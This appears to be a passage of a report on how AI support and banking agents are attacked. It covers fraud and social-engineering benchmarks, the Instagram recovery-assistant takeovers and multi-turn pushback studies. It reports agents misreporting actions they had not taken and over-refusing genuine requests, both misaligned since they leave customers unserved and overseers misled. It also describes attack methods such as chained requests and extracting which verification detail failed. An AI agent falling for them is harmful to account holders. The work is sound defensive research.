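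Simulating attackers has become harder. GPT-5.6-Sol, which played the customer in the main experiments, refused to play a dishonest one in some runs, so the researchers had to discard those conversations.

Agents still sometimes skip required look-ups, the habit behind the airline failures. In *POLICYGUARD*, Kang and colleagues also examined tasks in which the customer was entitled to a change. GPT-5.4 made 33.8% of its changes without first doing a look-up that the task required, compared with 18.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 14.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. An agent that skips the look-up can still reach the right result if the customer is honest, so a company that checks only final outcomes may not notice the problem until a customer lies.

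Agents can also fail to check eligibility properly when dealing with ordinary customers. In *τ²-Bench* conversations without an attacker, the tool-call monitor described in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) blocked 93 calls across 68 of 600 airline trials. It blocked 42 of these over whether a reservation was eligible for cancellation.

Making the agent consult the database would not fix every case. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), a benchmark in which agents work under a long rulebook, found that agents sometimes skipped a required check and carried on as if it had passed. In other cases, they ran the check, got the correct answer and then acted against it.

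## Banking agents facing fraudulent callers

A bank's agent can look up the right account, apply the right rule, and still help a criminal, because an account record shows who owns the account but often not where the money came from or why the owner wants to move it. An airline agent that looks up the right reservation and applies the right rule will usually reach the right decision.

Banks are already building agents for similar work. *Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes one at NatWest, a British bank, that questions customers who report fraud, scams or disputed payments and sends each case to a specialist team. The paper reports a 30.6% increase in accuracy on historical cases. The agent only sorts reports, so a customer's lie could at worst send a case to the wrong team.

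*FraudBench*, published in August 2026, tests agents that can move money. Dheeraj Mohandas Pai and Lu Xian built it at LeanMCP, a company that sells infrastructure for AI agents. Their simulated bank has 125 fictional users and 126 accounts. The agent has 17 tools, which let it read records, change contact details, reset a PIN, file a dispute or make a transfer. The bank's rules are spread over 698 internal documents, which the agent has to search. To verify a caller, the agent checks two of four personal details and logs the result. Callers have tools too, but they can use some of them only after the agent gives them access.

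Pai and Xian wrote 150 attack scenarios by hand and used 107 of them in the published tests. Those 107 consist of nine for each of ten kinds of fraud, plus 17 chained attacks, in which the caller works through several steps. In ten of the scenarios, the request satisfies every rule but one. For example, a caller asks for a cash-machine limit $10 above the maximum.

GPT-5.4 Nano, a small OpenAI model, played the fraudulent caller. The researchers avoided models such as Claude Fable 5 because these often refused the role. They checked by hand that GPT-5.4 Nano attempted each attack. Otherwise, an agent could pass just because the caller gave up. They also renamed accounts whose labels revealed the answer.

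### The same transfer after two different conversations

Suppose a customer asks the agent to move $4,000 between two accounts in the customer's name. The agent has verified the customer and the amount is within the limit, so it should make the transfer.

Now suppose the customer had said earlier in the same conversation that the money was another company's payroll. The final request and the account records are identical, but the customer is moving someone else's money through personal accounts, as a money mule does to help criminals hide where funds came from. The agent should refuse, or pass the case to a person and explain why.

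The notation used earlier shows why no rule about the final message can handle both conversations. The right decision depends on the whole history, u₁, r₁, …, uₙ. A rule that looks only at the account records s and the latest message has the form

q(s, uₙ).

Since s and uₙ are identical in the two conversations, q gives the same answer in both, so it either lets the mule's transfer through or blocks the honest customer's. A separate scoring model that reads a record of the chat has the same problem unless the record has a field for the source of the money.

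*FraudBench* gives other examples in which an earlier event makes a valid request unsafe. An agent may normally activate a card, but repeated failed attempts lock it until the customer visits a branch. Ordinary software can count those attempts and enforce the lock. The payroll admission is harder to handle because it exists only as a sentence in the chat. A system that prunes old turns, as C-PATH does, might delete it.

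The payroll scenario depends on a caller who reveals his purpose. A careful criminal would not mention payroll, and the bank would need other evidence, such as an unusual pattern of payments. The scenario tests whether an agent uses the evidence it has, which is easier than uncovering a hidden purpose. As with the airline agents, a caller could also start again in a new chat, where the agent might not see the admission.

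### What the four agents handled safely

Pai and Xian tested two Google models, NVIDIA's Nemotron-3 Ultra and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b:

| Agent | 90 single-fraud scenarios | 17 chained attacks | All 107 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 60 (67%) | 9 (53%) | 64.5% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 54 (60%) | 8 (47%) | 57.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 53 (59%) | 4 (24%) | 53.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 49 (54%) | 4 (24%) | 49.5% |

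Not all of the remaining 35.5% to 50.5% were successful frauds. Each scenario has about three written requirements, and the agent must meet all of them to pass. It must usually avoid revealing protected details and recognise the warning sign, and if it hands the case to a person, it must give the correct reason. An agent that refuses a transfer for the wrong reason can fail even though the caller gains nothing. If an agent met each of three independent requirements 87% of the time, it would pass 66% of scenarios.

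The next table lists the kinds of fraud from hardest to easiest, with the results of the four agents added together:

| Kind of fraud | What the agent has to do | Handled safely |
|---|---|---|
| Money mule | Refuse to move other people's money through a customer's account | 5 of 36 |
| Chained attack | Use evidence from earlier steps when a later request looks valid | 25 of 68 |
| Payment scam | Protect a real customer whom a scammer has persuaded to pay | 14 of 36 |
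| First-party fraud | Notice when a customer's own claim contradicts the account | 16 of 36 |
| Stolen personal details | Require stronger proof for high-risk actions | 20 of 36 |
| Account takeover | Stop stolen knowledge or recovery codes from giving control of an account | 24 of 36 |
| Synthetic identity | Apply the eligibility rules to invented or blended identities | 25 of 36 |
| Prompt injection | Treat instructions in records or messages as data | 27 of 36 |
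| Social engineering | Resist false authority, urgency and appeals for sympathy | 27 of 36 |
| Data theft | Release information only to people entitled to it | 28 of 36 |
| Card fraud | Keep freezes, activation locks and PIN rules in place | 30 of 36 |

Nemotron handled two of its nine money-mule cases safely, and the other three agents handled one each. The agents did much better when the caller relied on pressure or injected instructions, perhaps because developers have trained models against both for years.

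All four agents did worse on chained attacks than on the rest, which fits the idea that they lose track of earlier evidence. But chained attacks are also longer and involve more actions, so they would probably be harder even if history did not matter. To separate these causes, Pai and Xian planned to run the scenarios with an earlier failure or admission twice, once with the full conversation and once with only the latest message. They had not done this when they published, so the effect of history remains unproven. It would also help to test the same final request after a conversation with no failure or admission, when the agent should approve it, because an agent that refuses in both cases isn't using the history.

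### Finding the rule

In the tests above, the agent's search tool returned the policy documents written for the case. When Gemini 3.6 Flash had to find the documents itself, its score fell from 64.5% to 51.0%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, tested only under this harder condition, scored 55.1%.

*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) introduced the simulated bank that Pai and Xian reused, and tested agents there on legitimate customer requests. Even without an attacker, the agents struggled to find the right documents among about 700 linked ones and to reason accurately about the policies. A fraudulent caller may not need to deceive an agent that hasn't found the rule against the request.

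Pai and Xian attribute the whole 13.5-point drop to the search. That is plausible, but they had matched policy documents to only 21 of the 107 scenarios, so it is unclear how much the search tool helped in the others. The agent also had more search tools to manage in the harder condition, and three conversations in that condition failed for technical reasons.

### Knowing the caller and approving the request

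Verifying a caller means establishing who they are, while authorising a request means deciding whether that person may have what they ask for. A thief with stolen personal details may pass the identity check. Even a genuine customer may ask for something the bank must refuse.

The FraudBench results suggest that agents are weaker at authorising requests than at verifying identity. In money-mule cases, payment scams and first-party fraud, the caller is typically the real customer, so a correct identity check does not show whether the request is fraudulent. The four agents handled 35 of these 108 cases safely, or 32%. In account takeovers, misuse of stolen details and synthetic identity fraud, the caller uses a stolen or invented identity, and the agents handled 69 of 108 cases safely, or 64%. The benchmark does not group the cases this way, and the scenarios were not matched for difficulty.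 Excluding the money-mule cases raises the first group's rate only to 42%, so they do not explain the whole gap.

Agents often fail at verification as well. *KC-Bench* (Lyu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested shop agents with callers whose email address matched a customer record but whose name did not. The policy required the email, name and postcode to match before the agent disclosed or changed anything. Success rates for the nine models ranged from 11.8% for gpt-oss-120b to 73.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5. An agent had to point out the mismatch to succeed, so some failures may not have exposed any data. Lyu and colleagues argue that deployed systems should enforce the identity check with ordinary software, regardless of the model's output.

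An agent can also refuse a caller and still help them get past the check next time. Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues (2026), in *VAmoS Bench*, had 11 voice agents answer 3,300 simulated calls to a fictional bank's card desk. Each scenario produced 33 calls:

| What the caller did | Calls handled correctly |
|---|---|
| Tried to skip verification with a branch-manager story | 33 of 33 |
| Claimed that the bank had already verified them | 29 of 33 |
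| Tried to learn which detail had failed the check | 13 of 33 |
| Tried to learn a name or address on the account | 11 of 33 |
| Demanded a new card without the required freeze | 1 of 33 |

The third row matters because feedback makes guessing easier. Suppose a check uses two details with ten possible values each. A caller who learns only that the combination is wrong may need 100 attempts, but ten are enough if the agent reveals which details are wrong each time.

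In the last row, the caller's identity is not in question. The bank's procedure requires the agent to offer to freeze a lost card before replacing it, but the agents nearly always skipped this step when the caller insisted. As in the payroll example, knowing who the caller was did not settle whether the agent should do what they asked.

Six of the 11 agents ran on the same small model, GPT-4.1 mini, so the calls are less varied than one might expect from so many. Meyer and colleagues work for Veris AI, which operates the simulation platform. Like the airline agents, the banking agents often failed customers who weren't trying to cheat, completing only 52.2% of complex calls without adversarial pressure, compared with 73.4% of the adversarial calls.

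### Weaknesses in the FraudBench scores

Each agent attempted each scenario only once. With 107 scenarios, the 95% margin of error is about nine percentage points, too wide to rank agents with similar scores. The difference between the best and the worst is probably real.

GPT-5.4 Nano both played the caller and graded the conversations. The researchers had planned to check the tool calls and the database automatically too, but the published scores rely on the model's grades alone. The model can mark a conversation as safe because the agent refused in the end, even though the agent had already revealed a protected detail. Agents also sometimes misreport their actions. Meyer and colleagues found at least 27 cases in which a voice agent's statement did not match the record of its actions, including one in which the agent said it had cancelled an order for a new card when it had not.

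The tests include no legitimate customers, so an agent that refused every request might do well on many scenarios, although it would be useless to a bank. Pai and Xian acknowledged this and planned to pair attacks with legitimate requests.

The four agents also include none of the leading models from Anthropic or OpenAI, which further limits the results. In another test of financial agents, *FinVault* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found average attack success rates ranging from 6.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 50.0% for Qwen3-Max. The differences among developers were large, so FraudBench's range of 49.5% to 64.5% may not hold for other models. Even against Claude Haiku 4.5, at least one of eight attack techniques succeeded on 26% of FinVault's 107 vulnerabilities.

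LeanMCP has a commercial interest in showing that agents need better controls. Google Cloud supported the research with credits and computing, and a Google model ranked first. These are reasons to want an independent replication, though they don't show that the results are biased.

### Fraudulent messages without a bank

An earlier benchmark, *Fraud-R1* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), tested only whether models recognise and reject fraud in messages they read. It gave 15 models phishing emails, fake job advertisements and similar messages, and a language model judged their replies. The models had no accounts to protect, no tools and no rulebook.

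The collection contains 8,564 messages, half in Chinese and half in English. There are 2,141 originals and three stronger versions of each, which add credibility, then urgency, then an emotional appeal. If the model responds with a request for more details, it receives the next version, and it fails if it hasn't identified the fraud after four rounds. The model's replies don't change what the messages contain, so the attacker cannot adapt as FraudBench's caller can.

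Overall defence rates for the 15 models, all now old, ranged from 38.92% for GLM-3-turbo to 92.55% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A model's assigned role often made a large difference. GPT-4o resisted 76.7% of the fake job advertisements as an ordinary assistant giving advice, but 1.3% when it had to play the person who received the offer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate fell from 97.7% to 73.7% with the same change of role.

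Yang and colleagues conclude that agents acting in a role need more protection. Another explanation for the role-play figures is that a model playing a hopeful job seeker imitates someone who would believe the offer, even though it could recognise the fraud if asked. A bank's agent also has a role, but it is instructed to protect accounts, so these figures are a poor estimate of how often it would be deceived.

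*FraudShield* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) later improved the results on Fraud-R1 by marking suspicious phrases in each message and explaining them to the model. Across four models, the defence rate for single messages rose by an average of 23.9 points in the assistant role and 47.2 points in role-play. General instructions to be safe often lowered this rate. One reduced it from 70.7% to 56.5% for GPT-4o-mini in the assistant role.

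Xu and colleagues checked whether their method did any harm by testing the models on general-knowledge exam questions, and found no loss of accuracy. But exam questions look nothing like genuine messages from a bank or an employer, so this test could easily miss false alarms.

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured false alarms directly in *Rethinking Fraud Safety Evaluation*. They gave two small models messages from Fraud-R1 alongside a summary of risk signals, such as a risk score and reused organisation names. With the summary, the share of frauds refused by each round, averaged over four rounds, rose from 0.85 to as much as 0.98. However, the share of legitimate conversations refused also rose, from 36% to between 84% and 89%, which a test containing only attacks would have missed. Refusals depended mainly on whether a summary was present and much less on whether its risk score was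 high. Each run had only 20 test cases, but the increase in false alarms is far too large to be due to chance.

### Agents that pay on a customer's behalf

Fraudulent messages can cause direct losses when the model that reads them can also make payments. *SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested personal agents that handle a user's messages, money and passwords. A second language model played a scammer who posed as someone the user might trust and could reach the agent only through messages. An attack counted as successful if the agent made an unauthorised payment or leaked sensitive information.

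In the Chinese tests, the attack success rate ranged from 16.9% for GPT-6 to 84.3% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. In the English tests, which did not include GPT-6, the rate ranged from 38.8% to 94.4%. GPT-5.4's rate rose from 18.1% in Chinese to 43.1% in English, while Gemini 3.1's fell from 52.5% to 38.8%.

In one recurring failure, similar to the payroll case, agents judged each payment request separately and did not consider the growing risk, so a small payment could be followed by much larger ones. He and colleagues identified this pattern by examining failed conversations. They did not test whether reminding agents of earlier payments would help.

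The agents also rarely checked what the scammer told them. In the Chinese tests, they verified on average about one in seven of the claims that needed checking. Some avoided losses mainly by refusing requests. GPT-5.4 refused 45% of genuine requests from the user's contacts. An added safety instruction cut the share of attacks that succeeded against it in Chinese from 18.1% to 0.6%, but it then refused 55% of the genuine requests.

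An agent that checks claims can do better on both measures. He et al. trained Qwen3-8B on simulated attacks and rewarded it for verifying what it was told. The success rate of attacks in Chinese fell from 84.3% to 38.8%, and the model refused only 5% of genuine requests. Checking helps only if the agent can reach someone honest. Attacks succeeded much more often when the agent had no way to confirm the caller's story, although the scammer also knew more about the user in those scenarios, which may explain part of the increase.

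## Meta's support assistant and the hijacked Instagram accounts

FraudBench uses simulated callers and bank accounts, but in spring 2026 real attackers used an AI support assistant to take over other people's Instagram accounts. Meta, which owns Instagram, had given the assistant a role in account recovery, the process that lets locked-out users back in. According to press reports, a plain request to the assistant was enough to take over an account. Meta later reported that the attacks had affected up to 20,225 people.

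### What the assistant could do

Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) reports that Meta previewed the assistant in December 2025 and promised "faster and simpler" account recovery. At the launch in March, Meta (2026) wrote that the assistant would answer questions and carry out some requests, such as resetting a password, and would typically respond in under five seconds. Meta had also begun offering it to people who could not log in to Facebook or Instagram, starting with selected cases in the United States and Canada.

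Users needed better help. In a March 2024 letter published by their national association, NAAG (2024), state attorneys general had asked Meta to invest much more in preventing account takeovers. Complaints about takeovers had risen by 256% in Illinois and 740% in Vermont between 2022 and 2023. Recovering a locked Instagram account could take weeks, according to a security blog quoted by journalist Brian Krebs's site, KrebsOnSecurity (2026).

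A recovery system has to determine whether the person asking for help owns the account. The password is the usual proof, but the owner may have lost it, and a thief can make exactly the same request, so the system needs other evidence, such as access to the owner's registered email account.

### Six weeks of takeovers

US states require companies to report breaches of personal data. Meta's entry in the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) dates the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May, 44 days later. Some attackers may have known about the flaw earlier, because Engadget, citing the news site 404 Media, wrote that users of the messaging app Telegram had been discussing it since March.

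By 31 May, instructions were spreading through several Telegram channels. That weekend, hackers posted pro-Iranian images on the Obama White House's dormant account and the account of the US Space Force's chief master sergeant, as KrebsOnSecurity reported. The first report of the method, 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, also named the cosmetics chain Sephora as a victim.

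These accounts may not all have been hijacked by the same method. Meta confirmed the hack of the Obama account but disputed that the attackers had used the assistant, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*. A Meta spokesperson also called claims that hackers had used the flaw against world leaders "totally false", according to a BBC report republished by Class FM as *Instagram AI chatbot tricked by hackers to give access to others' accounts*.

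Many of the attackers wanted usernames to sell. Instagram's earliest users took the shortest names, and collectors pay a lot for them. The hackers who published a video of the method claimed to have stolen names worth more than half a million dollars in total, but they had reason to exaggerate.

Andy Stone, Meta's vice president of communications, said on 1 June that the company had resolved the issue. The next day, more users reported losing their accounts, and members of the Telegram channels claimed that the method still worked. Some said Meta had only removed the button that opened the assistant, according to Android Authority's *Instagram accounts continue to be hacked*. Meta later told state authorities that it had disabled the tool and removed the faulty code on the day it discovered the attacks. Meta's clean-up may have caused some of the late reports, because the company was sending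 reset notices and asking some users security questions when they logged in. This is a guess, and Meta's letter to the states does not mention the late reports.

### What the 20,225 includes

That letter, Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), is dated 5 June. In the copy sent to Nebraska, Meta explained that it counted a user if someone had reset the user's password through the tool, the user had not turned on two-factor authentication, and an unauthorised person had probably logged in. Two-factor authentication requires a second proof at login, such as a code sent to the owner's phone. Meta called its total of 20,225 an upper bound because some of the people who logged in may have been the real owners.

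The Maine listing does not specify whether the total is for the United States or the whole world, but the state figures suggest it is worldwide. Meta counted 30 affected users in Maine and 37 in Nebraska, and the two states together have about 1% of the US population. At that rate, about 6,700 users would be affected nationwide, a third of the total. This estimate is rough because attackers looking for famous accounts may have found more of them in California or New York.

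The total averages about 460 accounts a day over 44 days, but Meta has not published how the takeovers were spread over that time. It also has not published the number of attempts, so nobody outside the company can calculate an attack success rate.

Meta wrote that it did not know what personal information, if any, the attackers had accessed. They could have read private messages and seen contact details and dates of birth, and might have reached other services linked to the accounts.

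Meta cancelled all the unused reset links that the faulty code had produced. It also made every potentially affected user authenticate again before using their account, and told them to choose new passwords. It promised to fix the fault before relaunching the tool and to review similar recovery systems on its other platforms. It planned to send the formal notices to users on 19 June, 19 days after the discovery.

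### The missing comparison

Meta attributed the takeovers to a check that did not work. The tool could send a password reset link by email, and the software was supposed to confirm first that the address supplied by the user already belonged to the account. Write e for the address supplied and E for the set of addresses registered to the account. The software should send the link only if

e ∈ E.

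With this check in place, a thief who gives their own address gets no link, and if they give the owner's address, the link goes to the owner. The software does not have to work out who is typing, because only someone with access to a registered mailbox can use the link.

Without the check, the system sent links to addresses that had no connection to the account. It in effect treated the person chatting as the owner, largely on that person's word. Engadget reported that the assistant also seemed to rely on whether the user was in a familiar place, which is weak evidence because people can disguise their location. In the terms used for banking agents, this was a failure to verify the caller.

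The check also blocks owners who have lost access to every registered mailbox, and they are among the people who most need help. They need some other way to prove who they are. In its letter, Meta promises to compare addresses with existing account information but does not explain what the repaired tool will do for someone whose old address no longer works.

### A request that worked without persuasion

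The simulated customer in the IBM airline study examined the policy and invented facts to fit it. The Instagram attackers also had to lie, by posing as the account's owner, but the published reports describe no elaborate story, pressure after a refusal or hidden instruction. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that the attack hardly counted as prompt injection, and blamed Meta for connecting a support bot to a process that allowed account takeovers in one go.

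The attackers could also reuse the method without tailoring the conversation to each account, whereas the sentences that had worked against Cheng and colleagues' negotiation bot failed in other dialogues. Once somebody had posted the method, people with no special skill could use it on any account that lacked two-factor authentication.

Researchers can therefore learn little about persuasion from these conversations. But the conversations show how much harm an attacker can do without persuasion, and why a company should test plain requests before cleverer ones. This weakness is not unique to Meta, since GPT-4o's airline agent also granted many forbidden requests when the customer simply asked.

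### A fooled model or a faulty check

Many commentators said the assistant had been tricked. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at the telecom company Lumen, told KrebsOnSecurity that AI bots are as eager to help as human support staff and as vulnerable to persuasion. In *Hacking Meta's AI Chatbot*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) argued that Meta had probably blocked this tactic, but that there were many others and nobody could block them as a class. He concluded that chatbots built on language models are not trustworthy enough for this job.

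Meta blamed ordinary software, writing in its letter that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and that the bug was in "a separate code path". In *Meta Says Thousands of Instagram Accounts Were Breached*, a spokesperson told Gizmodo that some internal checks had failed but that "it wasn't due to the AI agent itself". In Meta's explanation, the assistant only had to collect an address and pass it on, and other software had to reject the wrong ones. If an ordinary web form had collected the addresses, the same bug would have let in anyone who typed one.

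The published facts fit Meta's explanation better. If the attack had depended on persuading the model, one would expect attackers to describe refusals and which arguments worked. Instead, they described a request that the assistant carried out. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, from this week in security, uses the language of trickery but also reports that the chatbot complied when someone simply asked. Comparing two email addresses requires no judgement, so there was no reason to leave it to a language model. By most accounts, two-factor authentication, which the assistant could not waive, still kept attackers out.

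Schneier's argument is strongest against a system in which the model decides who gets access. No list of forbidden phrases would have caught these requests, since an honest owner might use the same words. But if software outside the model refuses to send a link to an unregistered address, new ways of persuading the model cannot change where the link goes. His warning applies more fully to decisions that software cannot check against a record, such as whether a bank customer is moving someone else's money.

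Meta's claim that the tool worked properly is still too generous. Criminals have also deceived and bribed human agents, so The Next Web's *Hackers hijacked Instagram accounts by asking Meta’s own AI chatbot* overstated their reliability when it argued that a human agent would have verified the caller before adding a new email address. But a careful agent would at least have wondered why the owner wanted to use an unfamiliar address. An employee who knew that the software rejected unregistered addresses might reasonably have entered any address the caller gave. Whether this also excuses the assistant's behavior depends on what Meta had designed it to do.

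Meta has not disclosed whether the model could see the registered addresses, whether its instructions told it to compare them, or whether it ever refused a request or raised an alarm. Nor has Meta said whether the bug existed before the assistant or was introduced with it. If the bug is older, the assistant may have given the public access to a previously harmless fault. If Meta wrote the faulty code for the assistant, the failure is harder to separate from the AI tool.

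The press reports and Meta's letter also differ slightly about what went wrong. According to the reports, the assistant linked a new address to the victim's account. Meta wrote only that the system sent a reset link to an address that did not belong to the account. Linking a new address is more serious, because the attacker might be able to get back in after the owner changes the password.

Meta had a commercial reason to defend an assistant it had just launched, and no outside investigator has published an examination of the code. But Meta gave its explanation in a formal notice to state authorities, and the explanation is unflattering to the company, because a simple test with an unregistered address should have exposed the fault.

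Some reports connected the failure with job cuts. Android Authority cited a New York Times report of more than 8,000 layoffs at Meta, and unconfirmed reports that Instagram's trust and safety division had shrunk by 60%. In 2024, the attorneys general had raised a similar suspicion about earlier layoffs, but said they could not be certain of a connection. Nothing published shows that the cuts caused this bug.

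### How far two-factor authentication protected users

Early reports conflicted on whether two-factor authentication stopped the attack. The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* reported that the attackers had bypassed it entirely, and Quartz (2026) also described a bypass. Some victims said the same, according to CPO Magazine's *Hackers Hijacked Instagram Accounts by Tricking Meta AI Support Chatbot*. But the hackers who released the video said their method had failed against every account with two-factor authentication. KrebsOnSecurity concluded that even a code sent by text message, the weakest second factor Instagram offers, would probably have stopped the attack.

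Distinguishing password resets from logins resolves much of the disagreement. Engadget explained in a correction on 10 June that attackers had used password resets to target accounts with two-factor authentication but had not taken those accounts over. Meta likewise wrote in its letter that an attacker with a new password could log in only if the owner had not enabled two-factor authentication. An owner whose password stopped working could easily believe that someone had taken over the account, even if the attacker never logged in.

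Ambiguous wording may have added to the confusion. ZachXBT, a pseudonymous investigator, wrote on 31 May that the assistant could reset passwords "to any user without 2FA". The forum commenter Kissaki noted that this can mean either that the users had no second factor or that the attacker did not need one.

One report still conflicts with Meta's explanation. The security researcher Jane Manchun Wong said that someone had hijacked her secondary account, which had a four-letter username, even though she had enabled two-factor authentication. Android Authority reported her claim but did not confirm how the attacker got in, and the attacker may have used a different method. The hackers' admission is good evidence against a general bypass, because they had reason to boast of one. Meta's total of 20,225 cannot settle the matter, because it includes only users without two-factor authentication.

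## One message compared with many turns

The Instagram attackers succeeded with a plain request, while the simulated customers in the IBM airline tests had up to 30 turns to try to persuade the agent. How a company should test its system depends on how much the extra turns matter. A company can quickly try thousands of single messages, but if conversations succeed where single messages fail, such a test will miss many attacks.

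There are four common explanations of why an attack might work better over a conversation than in a single message. The attacker can adapt each message to the last reply. The attacker can also spread a request over several messages that each look harmless alone. The system rereads its own earlier answers, so it may build on a mistake it made in one of them. Each further message also gives the system another chance to fail.

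Researchers can test these explanations separately. If adaptation is essential, messages prepared in advance should do badly, as the reused sentences did against the negotiation bot. If repetition matters most, several separate messages should do about as well as one conversation of the same length. If the model's own replies matter, an attack should weaken when someone copies the whole conversation into a single message.

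### Accuracy lost without an attacker

Long conversations can make a model less accurate even when the user wants the right answer. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) measured this by splitting ordinary tasks into pieces. One task is a school maths problem about how long a boy needs to make 60 snowballs while some of them melt. In one condition, the model receives the whole problem at once. In the other, the first message contains only the question, and a simulated user reveals one more fact per turn, such as how many snowballs the boy makes in an hour.

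The researchers simulated more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models on six kinds of task, including programming and database queries. Average performance fell from 90% when the model received the whole task in one message to 65% in conversation, and it fell even in conversations of two turns. The comparison favored the conversations, because a model could try several times until it gave a right answer, but had only one try when it received the whole task at once.

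Most of the loss came from unreliability, which Laban and Hayashi define as the gap between a model's best and worst runs. The best runs were only slightly worse than with a single message. The models often answered before they had all the facts, guessing the rest. They then relied too heavily on those early answers when the remaining facts arrived. This supports the idea that a model builds on its own mistakes.

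*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) disputes the cause, arguing that the models can do the tasks but misread what the user wants, partly because the simulated users never correct a wrong assumption. When another model rewrote the user's messages to make the intention clear, the models regained much of the lost performance. An honest person would often correct a wrong assumption, but an attacker has no reason to do so when it helps the attack.

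The loss of accuracy also depends on when the user asks the question. In the medical benchmark MINT, GPT-5-mini lost almost no accuracy when the question came last. There is therefore no standard figure for how much a long conversation lowers accuracy, and each experiment needs its own control.

Without a control, a researcher can mistake this ordinary loss for the effect of an attack. Let c₁ and cₘ be the error rates without an attacker, in one message and over m turns, and let a₁ and aₘ be the error rates with one. The raw difference between the two attacks is aₘ − a₁. The difference that remains after subtracting the ordinary errors is

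(aₘ − cₘ) − (a₁ − c₁).

Laban and Hayashi's averages correspond to c₁ = 10% and cₘ = 35%. Suppose, for illustration, that attacks raised these rates to 25% and 55%. The multi-turn attack would appear 30 points more effective, but its advantage would be 5 points after subtracting c₁ and cₘ from the respective rates.

The subtraction is a rough correction, because an attack can only spoil answers that would otherwise have been right. In the example, the single message turns 15 of every 90 right answers wrong, or 17%, and the conversation turns 20 of every 65 wrong, or 31%, so the conversation is still clearly more effective. Readers can make either calculation if a study publishes all four error rates.

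The control also has to resemble the attack. Most experiments on pushback give the model the whole question at the start, so the 25-point loss does not apply to them. A better control for these experiments is a follow-up message that doesn't disagree with the answer, like the practical questions in Manoranjan and colleagues' medical study.

### Pushback on factual questions

*Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) tested nine reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, on multiple-choice questions from 39 subjects. The paper's counts imply that there were 700 questions. Whenever a model answered correctly, the user sent eight challenges, one per turn and in random order. The challenges contained no evidence. Some expressed doubt or named a wrong answer, and others appealed to expertise, majority opinion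 or the user's feelings.

| Model | Right at first | Average accuracy when challenged | Right answers kept through all eight challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.7% | 98.5% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 82.6% | 98.9% | 94.3% |
| Grok-3 | 85.3% | 97.7% | 93.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 82.3% | 96.3% | 86.8% |
| Grok-4.1 | 92.4% | 97.1% | 85.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.4% | 96.5% | 83.9% |
| Qwen-3 | 89.9% | 95.0% | 79.7% |
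| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.9% | 89.9% | 59.6% |
| Claude 4.5 | 94.9% | 86.3% | 47.7% |

The last column, calculated from the paper's counts, is the survival rate C_T from the medical experiments. It can be much lower than the average accuracy. Claude 4.5 gave the right answer after 86.3% of the challenges, but it kept fewer than half of its right answers through all eight challenges.

Many of the lapses were temporary: in 55% of the conversations in which a model gave up a right answer, it later returned to that answer and kept it. How much a temporary lapse matters depends on how the system uses the prediction. A doctor who reads only the final diagnosis may never see the lapse. An agent that pays a refund as soon as it agrees to one has lost the money before the model returns to the right answer. A user can also stop writing while the answer is still wrong.

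Li and colleagues summarise each conversation with a score that penalises early failures. If sᵢ is 1 when the answer at round i is right and 0 when it is wrong, the score is

Σᵢ sᵢγⁱ, with γ between 0 and 1/2.

Because γ is below 1/2, one early failure counts more than all possible later failures together. Eight of the nine models scored significantly higher than GPT-4o, the older comparison model, although the differences were modest. The exception was Claude 4.5, which had the highest accuracy before the challenges began.

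The paper suggests that several models used the challenges to correct errors, because their accuracy was higher when challenged than it was initially. The design doesn't support this conclusion, because models were challenged only on questions they had already answered correctly. The two accuracy figures therefore cover different sets of questions.

Repeating a challenge gives an attacker more chances to change a right answer, but later challenges succeeded less often than early ones. Across the nine models, 1,108 of 5,595 right answers changed at least once. The paper's categories imply that at most 118 of these, or 11%, changed for the first time in the last two rounds. If each model's risk of changing a right answer had stayed the same in every round, the figure would have been about 21%. A likely reason is that a model's weakest answers change early and the remaining ones are harder to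 change.

Naming a wrong answer accounted for 44 of the 101 failures that Li and colleagues recorded for Grok-4.1 but only 2 of the 46 for Grok-3, which fits poorly with their description of it as universally effective. Claiming to be an expert worked least well overall, whereas clinicians' opinions had a strong effect in the medical experiments. This may be because the clinicians named a disease, while the expert in this study says only that the answer is wrong.

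*Can We Trust AI on Climate?*, which UNESCO and University College London presented at the UN climate conference in November 2026, reports a larger loss. Das (2026) wrote in *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back* that researchers tested up to 33 models for the report in 13 languages, using nine datasets and 656 questions on climate policy. The best models answered 88% to 96% of textbook-style questions correctly.

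The researchers then challenged correct answers from 15 models. According to *AI gets climate science right* (Global Issues, 2026), they first simply disagreed, then claimed expertise and presented fabricated evidence. Accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points. Every model abandoned some correct answers, and some models endorsed the false claim that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change.

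Heath (2026), in *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information*, wrote that every model gave up on correct answers after repeated prompting. The models must have kept some of their correct answers, since a drop of 35 points from any of these starting levels leaves more than half the answers right.

Of the answers that changed, about eight in ten did so at the first disagreement. If the fall in accuracy equals the share of answers that changed, the first disagreement caused 25 to 28 percentage points of it, and everything that followed, including the fabricated evidence, added only six or seven. The attack was possible only from the second turn, because the user was objecting to an answer, but a third or fourth turn added little.

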